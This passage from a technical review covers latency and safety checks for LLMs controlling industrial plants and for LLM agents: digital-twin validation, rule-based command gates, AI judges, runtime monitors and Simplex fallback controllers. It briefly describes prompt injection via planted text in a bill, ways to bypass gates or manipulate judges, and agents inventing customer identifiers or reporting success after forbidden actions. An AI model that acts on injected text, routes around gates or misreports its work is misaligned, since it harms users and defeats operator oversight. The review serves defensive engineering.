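The researchers' explanation is that the physical heaters kept running on the previous command while the loop was processing the next one. By the time the LLM received a reprompt, the measured temperatures no longer matched the ones it had planned for, and the conflicting information led to more reprompts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 needed 59 reprompts on the hardware and 19 on the twin. A slower loop works from older readings, which can cause more rejections and slow the loop further.

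The twin avoided the problem because the researchers paused it for a fixed 30-second planning interval. Its 12.49 seconds is therefore the time the loop takes when nothing changes around it, and a real plant does not pause in this way. The comparison does not cleanly test the explanation, because the hardware trials also had varying starting conditions and room temperatures, and the longest single decision was on the twin. Still, the mean on the hardware was longer than the 30 seconds for which each action was supposed to run.

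Control was also worse than with a conventional PID controller, which computes its output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. On the hardware, the average error was 0.76 degrees with PID and 1.03 with GPT-3.5. On the twin, it was 0.21 with PID and 0.62 with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's error was therefore 35% larger on the hardware and nearly three times as large on the twin, although the paper's abstract calls the performance similar. GPT-4o gave smoother control, according to the researchers, but its average error on the twin was larger still, at 0.82. The two Llama models running on a local graphics card had errors of 1.88 and 2.12.

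These models are now old, and a current one might control the heaters much better. A faster model would also work from more recent readings, but they would still be off by roughly the rate of change multiplied by the decision time. If the tank in the earlier example heats by 0.5 °C per second, it warms by 17 °C during a 34-second decision. The validator could approve an action based on a reading of 70 °C when the tank has already reached 87 °C.

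There are two fairly simple ways to account for changes in the plant while a decision is being made. The simulation can start from the state the plant will probably be in when the decision is ready, instead of its state when the LLM received the prompt. The software can also check the approved action against fresh measurements just before executing it. A symbolic check adds very little time, but if it fails, the loop has to start again.

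The forecast should come from a simulator rather than an LLM. When the researchers had an LLM predict the heaters' temperature, its prediction was 0.09 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.31 degrees too high after 30. The true temperature rose by only about half a degree over those 30 seconds. In some calculations, the LLM left out the heat lost to the room or treated the whole 30 seconds as a single step.

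### When the rules already contain the answer

Running a smaller model on a local computer is one way to shorten the loop. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to control the temperature of a simulated room. At each step, the model chose strong or normal heating, strong or normal cooling, or no action. The table compares this model with two much larger ones on 1,500 decisions. Accuracy is the share of decisions that matched a set of expert rules. The last column is the mean time divided by the average number of tries.

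| Model | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Average reprompts | Approximate time per try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 96.67% | 3.84 s | 0.38 | 2.8 s |
| GPT-4o | 93.07% | 4.50 s | 0.16 | 3.9 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.47% | 6.28 s | 0.09 | 5.8 s |

The small model was the fastest. It took about 28% less time than GPT-4o per try, but only 15% less per decision because it needed more retries. In other tests in the same paper, it averaged 5.28 seconds per step. The paper reports only averages and leaves tail latency and tests on physical hardware to future work, so the experiment can't show whether the model would meet a hard deadline.

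At every step, the validator works out the action that the expert rules prescribe and accepts the LLM's proposal only if the two match. If the LLM runs out of tries, the system uses the rules' action. In the published procedure, the LLM therefore adds nearly four seconds to this task without changing the final action. The rules consist of a few temperature comparisons, which a PLC could make within a single scan.

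The experiment is still useful because the rules provide a known right answer, which lets the researchers measure how well a small model has learned them. Training raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 91.5% in a broader test. The researchers' longer-term aim is a controller that people can reconfigure in plain language, with a predictive digital twin in place of the rules. The results are evidence that a small model can imitate a simple controller, but they don't show that a plant with complete rules should use such a model.

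Requiring an action to match the rules exactly also blocks harmless actions. When the researchers renamed the heating command, the model's choices matched the rules only 74.1% of the time, yet the temperature stayed in its target range for 95% of the steps. Many of the mismatched choices were evidently good enough, and in a real plant each of these would have caused a false rejection and another few seconds of delay.

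An LLM is more useful where checking an answer is easier than finding one. A simulator can show that cutting the feed will save an overheating reactor, but something else must first propose the cut. Even so, ordinary software can compete with an LLM by simulating every action on a list and picking the best, as Vyas and Mercangöz did with a catalogue of single actions in a separate analysis of OperAItor. This becomes impractical when a recovery may combine three commands, each with many possible settings. An LLM could then narrow the search, but it would have to beat conventional search methods to justify its delay.

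The tutorial similarly advises against using an LLM if existing rules already cover the problem, if the plant must react within milliseconds, or if there are so few possible faults that engineers can program a response to each. By that standard, the route-finding experiment is also more a test of the models than a reason to use them, since a textbook search algorithm finds the shortest route through 25 modes without any retries.

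### A comparison on a simulated chemical plant

OperAItor, published in November 2026, provides newer measurements of the whole loop. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and has eight control loops, 22 alarms and a protective system that the LLM cannot override. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stop the plant if nobody intervenes. They compared five arrangements, including a second LLM as a judge and a set of rules that check whether an action is permitted and properly justified.

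The table shows results for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. In the "single decision" runs, the LLM made one decision when a fault appeared and another only if a new serious alarm or pump failure followed. In the "repeated decisions" runs, it could intervene every five minutes as long as the software detected the fault. The two sets of runs also differed in how the system diagnosed faults and explained rejections, so comparisons are fairest within a column.

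| Validation | Plant stops, single decision | Mean decision time | Plant stops, repeated decisions | Mean decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 of 20 | 8 s | 9 of 20 | 21 s |
| LLM judge | 6 of 20 | 20 s | 11 of 20 | 29 s |
| Rule checks | 5 of 20 | 28 s | 5 of 20 | 42 s |
| Rule checks and simulation | 7 of 20 | 99 s | 6 of 20 | 143 s |
| Digital twin | 7 of 20 | 118 s | 5 of 20 | 167 s |

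The digital twin reduced the number of stops from nine to five when the LLM could intervene repeatedly, but did not change the number when the LLM usually decided once. This is plausibly because an LLM that keeps adjusting a plant has more opportunities to upset it, so a validator has more to prevent. However, the researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

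The differences in decision time are much larger. In the single-decision runs with the digital twin, simulation took about 94 of the 118 seconds, or 80%. Even with an instantaneous LLM, a decision would still take over a minute and a half. A faster simulation would help more, as would simulating several proposals at once, but simplifying the plant model to speed it up might make it miss the problems it is meant to catch.

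The simulation paused during every decision, so none of the stops in the table happened because a decision came too late. The speed of each fault indicates whether a decision would arrive in time without the pause. The fastest fault, failure of the pump that returns liquid to the top of the distillation column, stops the plant after 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to 2 minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave about 290 seconds for a decision. An average decision time of 118 seconds fits within that limit. But with Mistral 7B, an open model running on local hardware, the digital-twin arrangement averaged 405 seconds, so the plant would have stopped first. The faulty pressure sensor takes over three hours to cause a stop, so even 405 seconds would be fast enough for that fault.

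The next test should keep the plant running while the system decides, and should use an imperfect twin. OperAItor's software already supports the first condition, and the researchers list both as future work. Results from other laboratories would also help, because Mercangöz, of Imperial College London, co-authored all four experimental studies described here.

### The right diagnosis with the wrong action

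Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADMITBench* that an LLM should not be judged only by whether it identifies the fault. It might correctly recognize that a reactor has lost its cooling and still recommend a harmful action, such as one that relies on a flow meter that may be faulty, skips a required step, or takes effect only after the reactor has passed its limit.

ADMITBench is a framework that tests an LLM's proposed action separately from its diagnosis. The LLM's answer becomes a structured record of the action, the suspected fault, the evidence, the LLM's confidence and how to reverse the action. Five checks then test whether the record is complete, whether its evidence is valid, and whether the action addresses the actual hazard, stays within the LLM's authority and the plant's procedures, and has acceptable physical consequences. The plant's engineers set the forecast length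 for the last check, so the LLM cannot leave out a delayed effect by choosing a shorter forecast.

A record that fails any of the five checks receives no score. If the framework averaged the results instead, a persuasive explanation could make up for a dangerous action. The framework's verdicts still depend on the rules and models that engineers have written for the plant, and a mistake in those would produce a wrong verdict every time.

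Misra and colleagues describe the method but test no LLMs, so they give no figure for how often a correct diagnosis leads to a bad action. Experiments with LLMs contain examples. In one set of tests by Vyas and colleagues, the system already had information that a pump was degraded, and GPT-4o-mini correctly chose an operating mode that avoided it. But when it then had to list the equipment to switch on, it often included the degraded pump. Half of those runs failed. In some OperAItor trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already running dry, although they had information about its level.

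An LLM can also fail to identify the fault and still respond correctly, by asking for another measurement, leaving the settings alone or calling an operator. ADMITBench counts these responses as correct when the evidence is poor or the LLM lacks the authority to act. One of its test cases, set in a distillation column, requires the LLM to escalate the problem instead of fixing it.

Leaving the settings alone isn't always safe, since 18 OperAItor scenarios stop without intervention. Escalation can be the better choice when no available action would work. In four of those 18 scenarios, the distillation column loses most of its cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action in their catalogue that kept the plant within its limits. They did not test combinations of actions, which might have succeeded.

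Without intervention, these four faults stop the plant between 9 and 13 minutes after the first failure. A loop that accepts only corrective actions could spend several of those minutes proposing and rejecting them, and would probably use all its allowed tries. If the LLM can escalate to an operator on its first try, the operator has most of that time to respond.

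## Rule checks and AI judges on an agent's commands

An LLM agent is a language model that can issue commands by calling software tools. A command gate is software that allows, blocks or escalates each of those commands. It checks whether the agent is permitted to issue the command, whereas plant validation predicts what the command will do to the process. For example, a gate should stop an agent responsible for one tank from changing the temperature of another, even if a simulation finds the change harmless. A gate can be much faster than a simulation because it doesn't have to predict a command's effects, but it will approve any harmful command that its rules permit.

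Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, describes a gate for agents that run on a developer's own computer. It intercepts each command, compares it with a file of written rules, and then allows it, denies it or asks a person. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate more narrowly, as a fixed function:

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

Their gates read the current state but never change it, and they don't call a language model. The same inputs always give the same verdict. If a gate rejects a command, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason.

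A gate protects the plant only if every relevant command passes through it and the facts it relies on are accurate. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) sets out both conditions for its own system, FORGE. If the agent's computer can also write directly to a PLC, the agent can bypass the gate. If the gate's reading of the machine's operating mode is out of date, the gate will check commands against the rules for the wrong mode.

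### One setpoint change, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a tank is at 70 °C, its highest permitted setpoint is 85 °C, and the setpoint may change by at most 2 °C per minute. An agent requests a setpoint of 78 °C.

| Check | What the gate compares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The agent's credentials with the list of agents that may heat this tank | Pass |
| Permitted range | The requested value with the limits, 60 to 85 °C | Pass |
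| Rate of change | The requested value with the present setpoint and recent changes | Fail: an immediate step of 8 °C |
| Operating mode | The tank's present mode with the modes in which the agent may act | Pass: in production, not cleaning |

The gate blocks the command and returns the reason. The agent then requests the same change spread over four minutes, and the gate allows it. The comparisons take almost no time, but the second request needs another LLM call, which may take several seconds. The gate could avoid that call by turning the sudden change into a gradual ramp itself. The plant would then be running a command that nobody proposed, so engineers should allow this only where the altered command is always safe.

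For the rate check, the gate has to add up the changes over the last minute, because eight requests of 1 °C within a minute each look small. The mode check needs a fresh reading, but the mode can still change after the gate reads it. If an operator starts a cleaning cycle at that point, the gate approves a command for a tank that is now being cleaned. The controller can prevent this by checking the mode again when it applies the setpoint, which fits easily into an ordinary scan.

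All four checks would still allow a slow rise to 84 °C in a nearly empty tank, so the gate does not replace plant validation.

### The time rule checks take

Aravind sent 14 scripted commands through AgentWall on a Mac. Decisions took 0.198 ms on average and 0.745 ms at most, but 14 measurements are far too few to estimate tail latency. Thirteen of the verdicts were right. In the other case, AgentWall blocked the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have asked a person first, because a rule against deleting the whole disk also matched the beginning of the command. The mistake was on the safe side, but on a production line it would be a false stop. For example, a rule meant to protect valve 1 could accidentally cover valves 10 to 19.

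FORGE applies rules to each command an agent issues and to the agent's history. It records which documents, messages and earlier actions could have influenced each command. It can therefore block an email that draws on both an untrusted document and a secret file, while allowing one that draws only on a public document. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research whose evaluation always finishes with a definite answer.

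Palumbo and colleagues timed FORGE on simulated airline customer service. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 ms at the server and 0.72 ms measured from the agent. Most of the delay therefore came from sending the request to the server and returning the answer, including contention inside the agent's own software. When the researchers replayed recorded requests to a warmed-up server, it handled about 24,000 decisions a second. This figure indicates how many agents one server could support, but not how long each command waits. FORGE also waits for its record of events to catch up before it decides, so slow recording delays the command.

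Some rules concern the order of events, such as a requirement to validate a file before using it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check such rules with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The rules start out as plain-language documentation, which an LLM translates into formal conditions. On 152 recorded agent runs, the whole process averaged 4.38 seconds per run:

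- 0.06 seconds to turn the log into a list of events
- 4.05 seconds for the LLM's translation
- 0.27 seconds for the solver's decision

VIGIL can save the translation and reuse it. A plant whose agents have a fixed set of commands could translate the rules before start-up, and the remaining steps would then take about a third of a second. Engineers would also have time to review the translation for errors, which they would need to do. In one case the documentation restricted only bulk changes to a calendar, but the LLM dropped the word "bulk" and VIGIL flagged a harmless change to a single event. The solver's 0.27 seconds is an average for a whole recorded run. A live gate would have to check before each command, so a long run would need many checks.

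All these measurements come from general software agents on ordinary computers, and none of the papers gives a worst-case bound. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. It compared the overhead of six enforcement systems. Five gave no figure in milliseconds, and the sixth gave only "milliseconds" per rule. None of the 38 studies reported how much the checks lengthened a whole task. AgentWall, FORGE and VIGIL are not among them, so the evidence is somewhat better than the review suggests, but it is still not enough to show that a check would meet a hard deadline. An engineer would have to time the gate on the plant's own hardware under a heavy load, or put the simplest checks, such as the permitted range, into the PLC program, where the limit on scan time also covers them.

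### When the rules cannot express the requirement

Some requirements are hard to write as rules. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The file contains an account number the agent has never used. The number might be from a genuine bill, or an attacker might have added text telling the agent to pay a different account, a way of hijacking the agent called prompt injection. Both cases involve an unfamiliar number from an untrusted source, so a rule treats them the same way. Blocking the payment would stop the user's legitimate request, but allowing it could let an attack through.

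A factory could face the same problem if an operator asks an agent to load the temperatures from a supplier's new recipe sheet, and all the values are new and within the permitted range. An AI judge can compare the command with the operator's request and with the place in the sheet where the value appears. In Agent-Sentry, the judge receives the user's request, the proposed command, the source of each value and a short excerpt from any untrusted document. It looks for values that come from an instruction where one would expect only data.

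Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this method. The judge will probably approve a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one, because it contains no suspicious instruction. A forged recipe sheet would probably be approved for the same reason.

A judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. Used alone with a carefully tuned prompt, the judge in Agent-Sentry allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With an untuned prompt, the same model allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks. Sequeira and colleagues call a judge "brittle" as the sole defence, because attackers can manipulate it through the text it reads. They cannot manipulate a numerical limit on a setpoint this way.

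Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with a judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to which they gave the full record of each run. The judge missed 24 of 72 violations, while VIGIL missed 3. The judge raised slightly fewer false alarms, 5 in 80 harmless runs against VIGIL's 8. The two were almost equal on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection in which a single action usually reveals the violation. The judge's weakness was therefore mainly in violations spread over several steps, such as when the agent skipped a check it should have made earlier. A newer model might miss fewer of these.

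A judge may also share the faults of the agent it checks. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify that plan when asked to criticize it. Using a different model as the judge should reduce this problem, but models trained on similar text could still make similar mistakes.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture that decides where to enforce each kind of rule. Under this design, a rule that the system must never break needs a check before or during the action, and instructions in the agent's prompt do not count as enforcement. In a simulated purchasing task, the system broke no such rules when the checks were always right. When Besanson made the checks unreliable, the number of violations depended mainly on how often the checks failed, not on how often a violation was possible. This result is largely expected from the design. An AI judge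 that wrongly approves 1 harmful command in 20 will let about 1 in 20 through, so it is a poor replacement for an exact rule, such as a temperature limit. Judges are more useful for requirements that no rule can express.

There is little industrial evidence on how rule checks and AI judges affect operations. In OperAItor's simulated chemical plant, adding an LLM judge made no clear difference to the number of plant stops.

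### Sending only the doubtful commands to a judge

Agent-Sentry reduces the cost of judging by using the judge only when cheaper checks are unsure. This is called tiered checking, and it works as follows:

1. A small classifier looks at the sequence of commands and the source of each value, and decides to allow, block or pass the command on. It has learned from earlier runs which patterns are normal.
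2. For a command that is still in doubt, an allowlist check looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers. It allows the command if the values are familiar and come from trusted sources.
3. The AI judge decides the rest.

The classifier settled 96.1% of commands, the allowlist settled 0.8%, and 3.1% reached the judge. The classifier and the allowlist together took less than 10 ms per run. The judge, a 35-billion-parameter model on two high-end graphics cards, took an average of 1.2 seconds per call. An average run contained two commands that needed checking, so the judge's average cost per run is:

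2 commands × 0.031 × 1.2 seconds ≈ 0.07 seconds

Sequeira and colleagues report a time of 0.073 seconds for the tiered system, compared with 2.4 seconds if the judge reviewed everything. The full system allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks, close to the results of the tuned judge alone. The main benefits of the tiers are therefore speed and less dependence on the judge's prompt.

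The average wait of 0.073 seconds is useful for estimating computing costs but misleading for deadlines, because about 97 in 100 commands wait a few milliseconds and the other 3 wait more than a second. On the packaging line, which has 18 ms of slack and makes 600 decisions a minute, about 19 decisions a minute would go to the judge and miss the deadline. Sending fewer commands to the judge would lower the average and reduce the number of late commands, but those still sent would wait just as long.

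The share of commands that reaches the judge also varies with the task. It was 1.0% in banking and 15.0% in shopping, where agents often use legitimate values from untrusted pages. When the researchers replaced the classifier with hand-written rules, 31% of commands reached the judge. By the same calculation, this raises the average to about 0.74 seconds per run.

In a plant, doubtful commands would probably come in clusters. A classifier trained on normal operation will recognize most routine setpoint changes. But during a fault, when time is shortest, the agent may propose combinations of commands that it has never used before, and many of these could go to the judge. Another test of Agent-Sentry gives some idea of the risk. When Sequeira and colleagues trained the classifier on one collection of tasks and tested it on another, the system allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs and wrongly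 stopped the rest.

A plant can limit the damage from a slow judge by setting a deadline and deciding in advance what happens if the judge misses it. For an ordinary setpoint change, the gate can block the command, which leaves the old setpoint in force. Blocking is much more dangerous if the command would cool an overheating tank. Engineers should write exact rules for such emergency commands so that the commands never have to wait for a judge.

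### The cost of a rejection

Even a fast check can cause a long delay if it rejects the command, because the agent then has to work out what to do instead. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that research drug side effects. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could query a database of drug labels, but the agents often skipped this step. FORGE blocked 40 queries over 15 runs, and the average run lengthened from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. If the blocks caused the whole increase, each one added about 3 seconds, thousands of times longer than the check itself. All 15 answers were still correct.

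Agents do not always recover so well. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on simulated airline and retail customer service. In the baseline, each model issued commands directly. In the checked version, it also planned each step, then checked its own proposed command against the company's rules. If it rejected the command, it could try again, up to three attempts in all.

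The checked version made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many LLM calls and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, though part of it comes from the added planning, and their experiment doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of checking. On the airline tasks, the larger model averaged 11.6 calls per conversation without checking and 25.0 with it. They don't report times, but if each call took, say, 2 seconds, the average conversation would lengthen from 23 to 50 seconds.

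This extra work hardly changed the share of tasks the models completed, and the share they completed without breaking a rule stayed below 6% in every setting. The larger model's verifier reportedly caught 94% of forbidden commands in the retail tasks, but nearly all of that model's successful retail conversations still contained a violation. These two results are hard to reconcile unless the 94% leaves out most of the violations found in the later audit. Most of the violations in that audit were made-up customer or order numbers. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the model looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. A verifier that only reads text has difficulty telling whether such a value is real. Sah and colleagues recommend using ordinary software to check that each identifier appeared earlier in the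 conversation or in a database result.

Dantas and colleagues summarize this study as evidence that enforcement reduces the share of tasks completed safely, and they rate the certainty of that claim "Very Low". The study's results do not support the claim. When the verifier had the company's rules, the smaller model's rate of safe completion rose from 0.7% to 4.7% on airline tasks and from 2.6% to 2.9% on retail tasks. The larger model's rate stayed at zero on airline tasks and rose from zero to 0.6% on retail tasks. These changes are small, but none is a reduction, and the models almost never completed tasks safely to begin with.

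Reddy and colleagues found a much larger benefit from rule checks, also in simulated airline customer service. The booking software carries out any correctly formatted command, even one that company policy forbids, so an agent could cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error message and report success. Of the failures they observed, 78% were silent in this way. Adding four gates that checked proposed changes against the booking database raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it does not show that the gates would help on new ones.

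The table compares these results with those from two of FORGE's tests. Each figure is the share of tasks the agent completed, whether or not it broke a rule.

| Study | Tasks and agent | Type of check | Completed without check | Completed with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sah and colleagues | Airline, GPT-OSS-20B | Same LLM verifies | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Sah and colleagues | Airline, GLM-4-9B | Same LLM verifies | 28.7% | 25.3% |
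| Reddy and colleagues | Airline, GPT-4o-mini | Four rule gates | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Airline, average of three larger models | Rules on commands and history | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Rules on the source of each value | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The studies used different models and versions of the tasks, so the rows are not a ranking. The LLM verifier and the rule gates may have performed differently because the gates looked up facts in the database, while the verifier had to judge the command from text, using the same model that had proposed it. When a gate blocked a forbidden cancellation, the booking stayed in place and the agent could still finish the task correctly.

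In FORGE's AgentDojo results, rule checks cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% but also stopped the agent from finishing about a fifth of all harmless tasks. A stricter set of rules, which blocked important commands whenever the agent had read untrusted text, cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of harmless tasks. Factories would face a similar trade-off with an agent that reads supplier documents or maintenance notes.

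The benefit of a gate also depends on what the equipment already checks. Reddy and colleagues found that gates added little in a retail test where the software itself refused forbidden changes. If a PLC rejects setpoints outside the permitted range, a second range check in front of it will rarely prevent anything, though it may give the agent a clearer reason for the rejection.

Gates can differ greatly in quality. One of the four airline gates produced nearly all the improvement, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Another was right in only 5% of its blocks. A plant could find inaccurate gates before they stop production by first running its gates in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, and having an engineer review the record.

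## Monitoring the running process and switching to a fallback controller

Plant validation and command gates run before the equipment moves, so neither can catch a valve that sticks after receiving a correct command. Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour against a formal specification while the system runs. A program called a monitor reads sensor values and commands as they occur, and raises an alarm or intervenes when they violate the specification.

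Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that runtime monitoring suits language models because a monitor can treat the model as a black box. Only the model's behaviour has to be verified, not its reasoning. In a plant, the cause of a problem hardly matters either, because a bad setpoint, a worn pump and an error in the digital twin can all show up as the same rising temperature.

A monitor can detect trouble only after it has begun, so enough time must remain to respond, and a fallback controller must be able to take over the plant.

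### From a written requirement to a monitor

Suppose a plant's safety rules require that "the valve closes within 200 ms of high pressure". Written as a timed formula, this becomes:

always (pressure high → valve closed within 200 ms)

A monitor for this rule needs only a timer and two states:

1. While waiting, it reads the pressure. If the pressure rises above the limit and the valve is open, it starts the timer and moves to the second state.
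2. While the timer runs, it reads the valve's position. If the valve has closed, it returns to waiting. If the timer reaches 200 ms first, it reports a violation.

Even this short rule leaves some decisions to the engineer. It doesn't specify whether the valve must still close if the pressure falls again after 100 ms. "Closed" could also mean either that the controller has sent the command or that a position switch has confirmed the movement, and only the second meaning would detect a stuck valve.

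If the monitor runs on a PLC with a 10 ms scan cycle, the timer can start nearly 10 ms late, so a valve that takes 205 ms to close could pass. Setting the timer to 190 ms would catch every late closure, but it would also flag some valves that closed in 195 ms, which the rule allows.

The timer that a monitor relies on may be wrong. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), which describes a tool for proving properties of PLC programs, examined the source code of two programs that run PLC logic on ordinary computers. One, Beremiz, reads the computer's clock at the start of each cycle. The other, OpenPLC v3, adds the nominal cycle time after each scan instead of reading a clock. If its nominal cycle is 10 ms but the scans really take 12 ms, a 200 ms timer runs for 240 ms. A monitor that relies on this timer would miss the delay when the controller is overloaded, so the monitor should have its own clock.

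A monitor that waits the full 200 ms can only report a failure, so it must act earlier to prevent one. If a backup valve needs 80 ms to close, the monitor must trigger it within 120 ms of the pressure rise, which is about 110 ms on the timer because the timer starts late.

### Measured overhead on small controllers

Checking one timer takes very little computing. It is harder to determine whether a monitor that intercepts commands from the controller to the equipment, and can change them, is fast enough for a loop of a few milliseconds.

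Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, built such monitors for a simulated water-treatment plant with three PLCs. Each PLC was a Raspberry Pi 4 (a small, cheap computer) running OpenPLC. Each monitor ran on an FPGA, a chip that can be configured to do a fixed task in hardware. Before each scan, the monitor passed the sensor readings to the PLC, and after the scan it collected the PLC's commands. It could let a command through, suppress it, or insert one that the PLC should have sent.

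The PLCs ran 100 to 1,000 scans a second and the FPGAs ran at 1 MHz, so a monitor on an FPGA could take at least 1,000 steps per scan. A rule covering 1,000 consecutive scans used 5% of the chip's resources, and one covering 10,000 used 13%. The network ports had a latency of 100 microseconds. Lanotte and colleagues call the overhead negligible.

That is fair for a 10 ms scan, but less clearly so for a 1 ms scan. If a message takes 100 microseconds each way between the PLC and its monitor, the round trip takes 2% of a 10 ms scan and 20% of a 1 ms scan. The network software on the Raspberry Pi would probably add to this delay. On a motion controller with 50-microsecond cycles, a one-way trip would take two cycles.

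The monitor can instead run on the controller, as Garcia, Zonouz and colleagues proposed in *Detecting PLC Control Corruption via On-Device Runtime Verification*. This removes the network trips but adds the monitor's running time to each scan, and an intruder who takes over the controller may be able to disable the monitor too. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) gives a typical scan time of 1 to 100 ms. A monitor that took 0.5 ms (an illustrative figure) would use 50% of the shortest scan and 0.5% of the longest.

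The water-treatment experiments also showed that a fast monitor still needs the right rule. Lanotte and colleagues loaded the PLCs with five kinds of malicious code. In the first attack, one PLC ignored requests to close a valve, and the second tank overflowed. The monitor didn't prevent this because its rule was about switching off the pumps when the first tank was full, and the PLC never broke that rule. Once the researchers added a rule that every request to close the valve must lead to a close command in the same scan, the monitor sent the missing command itself and the overflow stopped.

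The monitors' design assumed that the sensors were trustworthy, and the simulated plant had little noise. Lanotte and colleagues warn that in a plant with large disturbances, a monitor might classify ordinary variation as an attack and intervene when the controller was working properly.

### The Simplex architecture

Inserting a missing command works when the right command is obvious. Often it isn't, and the monitor then needs another controller that can run the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described the arrangement, called Simplex, that most later work builds on.

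They were concerned with software upgrades, and describe a research department that improved a process on a pilot plant but couldn't get the change into the factory. The line manager refused because the last attempt to modify the PLC code had taken the process down and cost thousands of dollars. An LLM poses much the same problem, since it may run the plant better on most days but nobody can verify it beforehand.

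Simplex has three parts, here under the names that later papers use:

- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- The baseline controller, or fallback controller, is simple enough for engineers to trust.
- The decision module watches the plant and chooses which of the two is in charge.

Sha and colleagues divide the plant's possible states into operational states, in which it works normally; mishap states, in which it causes damage or injury; and the hazardous states in between. The decision module can't wait until the next state would be a mishap to switch to the fallback controller, because physical equipment has inertia. For example, no braking system can stop a car travelling at 100 km/h if it is one metre from a wall.

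The decision module therefore tests whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe if it took over after the next command. If so, the advanced controller stays in charge, even if its command looks odd. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the flight controls of the Boeing 777 as an example. The normal controller is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft, while the secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The new controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the old one can handle.

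The fallback controller must take over on time even when the advanced controller malfunctions. A program stuck in a loop could use up the processor and keep the fallback from running, so Sha and colleagues suggest giving the fallback a higher priority. They also describe a three-computer version in which two computers monitor the one in control and vote to replace it. They prove that the replacement happens within twice the longest sampling period after a violation becomes detectable, which is 100 ms for a 50 ms period.

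### How delay becomes a safety margin

The decision module can let the plant run close to its limit only if it can react quickly. Let *r* be the fastest rate at which the plant can drift towards the limit, *D* the total delay before the fallback takes effect, and *O* the overshoot, which is how much further the plant drifts after that. The plant can move by at most *r* × *D* before the fallback acts and by *O* afterwards, so the decision module must switch at least this far from the limit:

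safety margin = *r* × *D* + *O*

The delay *D* includes the sensor's lag, the wait for the monitor's next reading, the decision, the handover and the time the actuator needs to respond.

In an illustrative case, a reactor normally runs at 70 °C, must stay below 90 °C, and can warm by 0.5 °C per second. When the fallback controller opens the cooling valve, the warming rate falls steadily to zero over 12 seconds. The rate averages 0.25 °C per second during that time, so the overshoot is 3 °C.

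| Total delay | Drift during the delay | Margin with overshoot | Latest switching temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 s | 0.1 °C | 3.1 °C | 86.9 °C |
| 4 s | 2 °C | 5 °C | 85 °C |
| 60 s | 30 °C | 33 °C | 57 °C |

Increasing the delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds reduces the reactor's operating range by about two degrees, which many plants could accept. With a 60-second delay, the decision module would have to switch at 57 °C, so the reactor could never reach its normal temperature. The beverage plant's 35-second alerts would also be too slow here, because the module would have to switch at 69.5 °C. A slow monitor can still be safe, but the plant has to run further from its limit, which may slow the reaction and yield less product.

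Each term must be a worst-case value. Many reactions speed up as they get hotter, so the rate near the limit may be well above what operators usually see. If the reactor could warm by 1 °C per second, the drift in the table would double. The delay must be the tail latency, not the average. A sensor that can read 1 °C too low adds another degree.

The LLM's response time does not appear in the formula, as long as neither the decision to switch nor the fallback waits for the LLM. A model that takes 20 seconds to choose a setpoint needs no more margin than one that takes 1 second. But if an AI judge decides when to switch, its response time adds to the margin. A judge that takes 4 seconds would add 2 °C in this example, and more whenever its answer was late.

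Overshoot is easy to neglect when designing a backup controller. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing design methods don't set a real-time deadline for correcting the plant's course. A fallback that is certain to cool the reactor eventually is not enough if the temperature passes 90 °C first.

### Black-Box Simplex

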